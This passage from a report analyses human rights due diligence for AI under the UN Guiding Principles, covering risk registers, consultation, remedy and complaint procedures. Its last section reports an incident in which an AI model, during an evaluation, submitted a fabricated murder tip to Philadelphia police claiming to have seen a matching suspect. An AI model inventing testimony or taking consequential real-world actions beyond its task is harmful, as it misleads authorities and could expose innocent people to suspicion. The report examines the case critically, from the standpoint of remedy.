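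The 2025 proposal for "getting to no" is directly relevant to the "what", but Allison-Hope and colleagues do not specify how severe a harm must be for a company to cancel a product, or who inside the company could insist on a refusal.

They recognise that refusing to release a system may achieve little if another company releases a similar one. Allison-Hope had expressed frustration in 2024 about persuading a large technology company not to make a sale, only for a small one to provide the same product with less scrutiny. Under the UNGPs, each company is still responsible for its own involvement in a harm, so a competitor's willingness to sell would not be an excuse.

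### From single assessments to continuing due diligence

Allison-Hope has noticed that human rights assessments quickly go out of date. A product gains new features, a coup or conflict changes the setting, or customers use the product in ways its designers did not expect. Companies may then measure their progress against recommendations that no longer make sense. Allison-Hope considers generative AI the perfect illustration because the technology, its uses and its setting are all constantly changing.

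The UNGPs already require ongoing due diligence, so this criticism is about how companies apply them. It is more credible from someone who has made a career of such assessments, although companies may also pay consultants to help with ongoing due diligence.

Allison-Hope and colleagues suggest that a company keep a formal register of the most important risks to people and society and update it over time, instead of relying on single assessments. The company would review its mitigations every quarter or year, talk regularly to outsiders who understand the current social context, and use complaints to learn how risks are changing. Specialists would work within product development from the start. Allison-Hope and colleagues think this approach could be more practical for small companies whose products spread quickly. They also recommend borrowing real-time threat intelligence and incident response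 from cybersecurity where attackers keep changing their tactics, because an annual review may be too slow.

In the invented example, a second police force might buy the face recognition software, raising the scope score for wrongful arrest from 1 to 2. Its sum would rise to 11 and its product to 40, putting it first by either method. A company relying on last year's assessment would still be using the old scores.

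Allison-Hope also wanted companies to publish their registers. The model for this is Item 1A of Form 10-K, the part of an American listed company's annual filing that sets out risks to the business. A social media company might state that terrorist content may be available on its platforms, then explain in a paragraph or two how this could affect people and how the risk may develop. Allison-Hope hoped in 2024 that companies would be doing this within a decade.

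Companies often publish their human rights policies but rarely their human rights risks. Allison-Hope assumes they fear bad publicity and do not want to disclose what their competitors keep private. The risks in Form 10-K attract hardly any press coverage because every company has to list them.

A company that published a register voluntarily would not have that protection. Allison-Hope expected new EU laws to transform this kind of disclosure, but the EU has since narrowed its due diligence directive. A long list of risks would also have limited use unless the company showed which it considered most severe. In the 2025 paper, Allison-Hope and colleagues keep the idea of a register but do not ask companies to publish it. Instead, they ask that company reports describe risk management methods and their results in enough detail to help investors and other stakeholders make decisions.

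## Consulting affected people and providing remedy

A company that ranks harms without consulting the people affected has to guess how severe those harms would be for them. Consultation can reduce this guesswork, and remedy deals with the harms the company fails to prevent. Allison-Hope has written a good deal about consultation but much less about remedy.

### Whom to consult, and when

Under Principle 18, a company should hold "meaningful consultation with potentially affected groups", scaled to its size and the nature of its work. According to the United Nations commentary, the company should speak to these people directly, allowing for language and other barriers. It should turn to substitutes such as independent experts, human rights defenders and civil society groups only where direct consultation is impossible. The developer of a hiring tool, for example, would talk to job applicants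 before consulting professors of employment law, and would pay special attention to applicants from groups at greater risk of discrimination.

The company keeps consulting affected people after the assessment, when it tracks its response. Under Principle 21, it also makes sure that nothing it publishes puts them at risk. OECD Watch notes that the OECD's 2026 guidance for AI emphasises engaging with affected people at every step of due diligence.

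Allison-Hope and colleagues follow the OECD in defining meaningful engagement as two-way, conducted in good faith and often held before the company decides. They separately define effective engagement as engagement that leaves both sides satisfied with how it went and what it achieved. The second test is hard to pass, because a company that listens carefully to objections and then launches the product unchanged may have engaged meaningfully but is unlikely to have satisfied the objectors.

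Allison-Hope also describes more mundane tensions over whether the budget is large enough, how much of the analysis the assessors can share, and whether the company is willing to listen to the results.

### Outside experts and people on the spot

The tension that worries Allison-Hope most is that organisations in the United States, Britain and the European Union may want something different from the people a company affects. They differ most when a company is deciding whether to enter, stay in or leave a conflict zone or another high-risk country. People outside the country often emphasise the risks of doing business there and lean towards leaving, while people inside often emphasise the value of well-run companies and the risks of losing them. Allison-Hope gives the example of companies rushing to leave Russia and Myanmar, which may have led to worse outcomes for people living there.

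The observation comes from long experience, but Allison-Hope gives no figures or interviews to support it. What a company learns may also depend on which insiders it hears from. People under a repressive government may not feel free to tell a foreign company to leave, and those easiest to reach may work for the company or depend on its services.

The UNGPs give each side some support. They say a company should weigh the harm that leaving would do, which favours the people inside the country. But under Principle 23 a company should treat the risk of contributing to gross abuses as a matter of legal compliance wherever it operates, and local support for staying would not remove that risk. The commentary also advises companies in such places to consult outside experts, including governments and civil society. Experts therefore have a role in the cases that concern Allison-Hope most, even when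 the company can reach the people affected.

### Four difficulties

Allison-Hope and colleagues name four obstacles to good engagement: scale, skill, expertise and experience. Scale is a problem because AI can affect anyone, anywhere, on any subject, and its effects vary with the setting. Engagement requires skills such as empathy, negotiation and conflict resolution, and enough knowledge of research ethics to protect participants' privacy and safety.

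Engineers who understand a system have often not lived with its consequences, and the people it has harmed may know nothing about data science. The authors compare this to environmental policy, where people who breathe polluted air can see the problem quite differently from those who write the regulations. A company has to make up for these gaps in knowledge, as well as gaps in power and money.

They suggest measuring public opinion on a large scale, which can show where the public disagrees with experts. A survey can reach many people but allows little dialogue, since respondents usually cannot question the company or raise a subject it left out. By the authors' own definition, a survey can supplement meaningful engagement but cannot replace it. They want companies to prioritise people most at risk of becoming vulnerable or marginalised, including those outside the United States and the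 EU and speakers of less common languages.

### Regulated consultation

The Digital Services Act and the EU AI Act both refer to stakeholder engagement. Allison-Hope and colleagues welcome this but warn that close regulation could turn engagement into a formality, removed from the company's real decisions. Staff in user research, content policy and similar teams already talk to outsiders to "run the business". If the law requires separate meetings, those meetings will compete for the same outside groups' limited time. They may also draw resources away from countries where the risks are greater but regulation is weaker. Participants will also speak less freely if they expect others to record the discussion and scrutinise it for years.

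The point about frankness is sound. A dissident who describes how the police use a product could be in danger if the company published a transcript. But outsiders cannot check a confidential conversation. The authors propose that regulators accept anonymised summaries as evidence. If the company writes the summary, a reader cannot tell whether the company left out the strongest objection, or whether it met anyone who objected at all.

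The co-authors work for Google, which the Digital Services Act regulates, and their proposal would let a company count meetings it already holds. They give no example of a regulated consultation that became a formality. Their examples of engagement in support of the Act, hosted by the Global Network Initiative and the Digital Trust and Safety Partnership, are favourable.

A company can keep a conversation confidential from the public and still disclose it to a regulator. It could let an independent auditor inspect the full record, and publish only the participants' requests and the changes it made in response. The authors propose part of this when they ask companies to be more open about how they use what they hear.

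### Cause, contribution and direct linkage

Once consultation reveals a harm, someone has to decide which company must deal with it. The table uses a hypothetical hiring tool to show the difference between causing a harm, contributing to it and being directly linked to it, and includes what Principle 22 requires for remedy.

| Involvement | Invented example | Action | Remedy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cause | An employer (the deployer) rejects qualified applicants because of the tool's biased scores | Stop | Provide it or cooperate in it |
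| Contribution | The developer trained the tool on biased records and did not test it | End the contribution and use leverage over the employer | Provide it or cooperate in it |
| Direct linkage | The developer's tool is sound, but an employer breaks the contract by using it to screen out trade unionists | Use leverage, try to gain more, and consider ending the relationship | Not required, though the developer may help |

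Linkage is the most complicated case. Before ending the relationship, the company also has to consider how severe the abuse is and whether the relationship is crucial, meaning it provides something essential that the company cannot reasonably get elsewhere. A company that stays should be able to show what it is doing to reduce the harm, and accept the legal, financial and reputational consequences of staying.

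The distinction between contribution and linkage matters most because, of the two, only contribution brings a responsibility to provide remedy. A developer facing expensive claims therefore has a reason to call itself merely linked. A company can also move from linkage to contribution as the facts change. If the developer in the last row learned that the employer was screening out trade unionists and renewed the contract anyway, it would be hard to argue that the developer had not contributed to the harm.

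A deployer also cannot simply trust its supplier. Jones's paper for Chatham House describes a 2020 case in which the Court of Appeal criticised South Wales Police for not taking all reasonable steps to satisfy themselves that facial recognition software they had bought was free of racial or gender bias. There was no evidence that the software was biased, but the police still had a duty to check, and the supplier's commercial confidentiality did not excuse them from it. That duty came from British equality law and applied to a public body, but a private deployer following the UNGPs would have to ask the same questions.

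### How to divide the effort

Allison-Hope believes the field pays too little attention to deployers. For technology sold to businesses or governments, Allison-Hope would divide effort about equally between developers and deployers, but developers seem to get about 90% of it. Deployers such as banks, retailers and governments decide how to monitor employees, use customers' data and control access to essential services. Developers often cannot see these decisions, typically for good reasons such as privacy controls. Allison-Hope also wants more study of resellers and systems integrators, which deal with both developers and deployers.

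These figures are an impression, and the 90 may partly reflect Allison-Hope's clients, who were mostly technology companies. The claim behind the figures also varies within the 2024 paper, where a heading gives deployers "as much influence" as developers and a footnote referring back to it gives them "more influence".

Allison-Hope and Hodge had already called for attention to the whole AI value chain in *Beyond the technology industry* (2018). BSR pointed out in *Four Reflections on the Human Rights Implications of Artificial Intelligence* (2018) that mining, farming and transport companies were exploring AI too. It later observed that most of the retailers it had spoken to lacked the internal review processes of large technology companies. This supports the claim that deployers need more attention, though not any particular ratio. A company that runs a public chatbot on its own model is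 both developer and deployer, so it can't share the work with another company.

### Several companies acting together

Some harms involve so many companies that none can deal with them alone. Allison-Hope gives the example of a telecommunications company that has hundreds of staff in a country but cannot see what people post online, while a social media company can see the posts but may have no staff there. The right action also varies by company. For example, removing a harmful post is more suitable for the social media company than for an app store or a telecommunications provider.

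Allison-Hope and colleagues add that terrorists and people who sexually exploit children move between services, so companies share warning signals through the Global Internet Forum to Counter Terrorism and the Tech Coalition. They recommend similar cooperation on AI, through bodies such as the Partnership on AI and the Frontier Model Forum. The UNGPs support this because a company can increase its leverage by working with others.

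Cooperation can also spread mistakes. If one company wrongly flags a person and the others act on the signal, that person could lose several accounts at once without knowing where to complain. Under Principle 30, joint initiatives should ensure that effective complaint procedures are available. Allison-Hope and colleagues do not mention this when they recommend such initiatives.

### Remedy in Allison-Hope's work

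At the UN Forum on Business and Human Rights in November 2017, Allison-Hope introduced a session on how to provide remedy when machines make decisions. According to Digital Watch's *Remedy against the machine* (2017), much of the discussion was about other topics, including transparent data, better programming and jobs lost to robots. Google's representative did mention redress for breaches of data protection.

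A week later, in *How can we ensure access to remedy*, an extract from a BSR post also called "Remedy against the machine", Allison-Hope (2017) argued for looking at remedy from the point of view of the person harmed. Very few people know how AI works, so those it affects need a way to take part in discussions about its use. Allison-Hope also called for assessing whether the remedies being developed for AI met the UNGPs' criteria. The following year, in *Why a rights-based approach?*, Allison-Hope and Hodge (2018) included access to remedy among their ten beliefs.

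The later papers do not build on this. None of the 25 insights in the 2024 paper or the ten in the 2025 paper is about remedy. In the 2025 paper, Allison-Hope and colleagues value complaints mainly as information about changing risks. BSR has since gone further without Allison-Hope by including a separate guide to remedy for harms related to generative AI in its *Practitioner Guidance for Human Rights-Based AI Governance* (2025).

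### Complaint procedures

Remedy can be an apology, compensation, the return of what a person lost, a penalty or a guarantee that the harm will not happen again. People may seek it in court, from a public body such as an ombudsman, or from the company itself. Under Principle 29, companies should set up or join a complaint procedure for the people they may harm. Complainants do not have to allege a human rights abuse or try other routes first, and the company should not use the procedure to keep them out of court.

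Principle 31 lists eight criteria for an effective procedure. For applicants rejected by the hiring tool, they would mean roughly the following:

- Legitimate: applicants trust the procedure, and the company cannot interfere with its fair conduct.
- Accessible: applicants know about it and can use it despite barriers such as language, cost or fear of reprisal.
- Predictable: each stage has a known process and an approximate time limit.
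- Equitable: applicants can get the information and advice they need to argue their case.
- Transparent: the company keeps complainants informed and publishes enough about the results to build confidence.
- Rights-compatible: outcomes are consistent with international human rights.
- A source of continuous learning: the company looks for patterns in the complaints and changes its practices.
- Based on dialogue: the company consults likely users on the design and seeks agreed solutions. If someone has to rule on a complaint, it should be an independent third party.

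AI makes several of these criteria harder to meet. Applicants who don't know that software rejected them have no reason to complain about it. Those who do know may need data on how the developer designed and tested the system, as Jones notes in the Chatham House paper. In 2017, a US court found that teachers in Houston had no meaningful way to check an algorithm's scores, which could affect whether they kept their jobs. The school district later settled the case and stopped using the system.

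Jones also observes that individual complaints work better for serious harm to a few people than for harm to many. An AI system can repeat the same error thousands of times, and most of the people affected may never complain. Jones therefore recommends letting groups and their representatives challenge a whole system instead of a single decision.

### National Contact Points

A person who cannot get a remedy from the company can complain to one of the National Contact Points that governments run under the OECD Guidelines. Trade unions and campaign groups can also bring complaints. The office first decides whether a complaint deserves further examination. If so, it offers to mediate, and when the process ends it publishes a statement, which may include recommendations to the company.

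A National Contact Point cannot force a company to take part, order it to pay compensation or fine it. Its influence depends on publicity and the company's willingness to cooperate. Still, it gives complainants a forum outside the company, and the 2023 update to the Guidelines gives them clearer grounds for complaints about technology. Australia's National Contact Point has publicised the OECD guidance on AI, so companies there have less excuse for not knowing the guidance's recommendations.

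### What company principles offer

Companies usually promise less in their AI principles. Google's principles, for example, mention "feedback mechanisms", which may let a user report a problem but do not commit Google to putting it right. Jones finds that many sets of AI principles, from companies and others, do not provide for remedy. They commonly include accountability, but this often means audits, impact assessments or oversight. An audit may prevent further wrongful rejections without helping a job applicant who has already been rejected.

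Critics call remedy the least realised of the three UNGP pillars in technology. Jones comes close to this view, finding no clear "remedy pathway" for people whose rights AI has violated. A report to the UN Human Rights Council describes national legal remedies for business abuses in general as "patchy, unpredictable, often ineffective and fragile". Neither source compares the three pillars directly, so the critics' ranking is plausible but remains a judgement.

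Official guidance on remedy is also thin. The OECD's AI guidance covers it more fully than other frameworks do, but only about two of its roughly 30 pages on the six steps are about remedy, compared with 13 on preventing and mitigating harm. Some of those 13 pages are also relevant because, according to the law firm Freshfields, the OECD recommends complaint procedures when a company deploys a system.

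### The false tip in Philadelphia

On 18 July 2026, an AI model sent a false tip about an unsolved murder to the Philadelphia police. Anthropic had asked the model, Claude Haiku 4.5, to invent and perform example tasks on randomly selected web pages. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Says Its Claude Model Sent Philadelphia Police a False Homicide Tip* (2026) quotes the company's account. The instructions forbade Claude to log in, enter personal data or submit anything destructive, but did not rule out submitting forms. Claude wrote that it recalled seeing "someone matching the description" near the scene, although the page contained no description of the killer.

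Anthropic found the tip in its test logs on 28 September, according to Novaknown's *Claude Was Told Not to Submit Anything Destructive* (2026). Fortune's *Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026) reports that the police learned of it only when the company told them on 7 October. They then found the message in the website's records, marked as spam and never forwarded, and called the delay "unacceptable". On 9 October, Anthropic published *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026), in which it judged that this and similar cases had "minimal real-world impact".

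The following analysis under the UNGPs is this report's own, not Allison-Hope's or Anthropic's. Anthropic developed the model and ran the test, so it caused any harm that resulted and was not merely linked to it. The people at risk were the victim's family, the investigators, and anyone the police might have questioned because of the tip. The actual harm was small because a spam filter happened to catch the message. The potential harm was more serious, since a false witness can waste investigators' time or direct suspicion at an innocent person.

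The notice to the police came 81 days after the tip and nine days after Anthropic found the tip. The UNGPs set no deadline, but a tip about a murder can affect an investigation at any time, so the nine-day delay is hard to justify. Fortune mentions no notice to the family.

Remedy would start with correcting the police record, so that nobody later mistakes the tip for evidence. Anthropic would also owe the police an apology and compensation for any time they spent on the tip. It could offer the family an explanation through the police, who could first ask whether the family wanted one. Remedy also includes a guarantee against repetition. Anthropic said it was changing its training and had switched off live internet access for all its internal evaluations until it could confirm that its monitoring reliably catches such behaviour. These are substantial steps, but the company alone would decide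 when the monitoring was good enough. An outside check would fit better with the rule that a company should not decide complaints against itself.

A complaint procedure would not have uncovered the tip, because nobody outside Anthropic knew there was anything to complain about. Anthropic could find it only in its own logs, so remedy for harms of this kind depends on how quickly a company reviews its records and tells the people affected. Consultation would have been just as difficult, because Anthropic could not ask the owners of randomly chosen websites for their views in advance. It could have run the test on copies of the pages instead.
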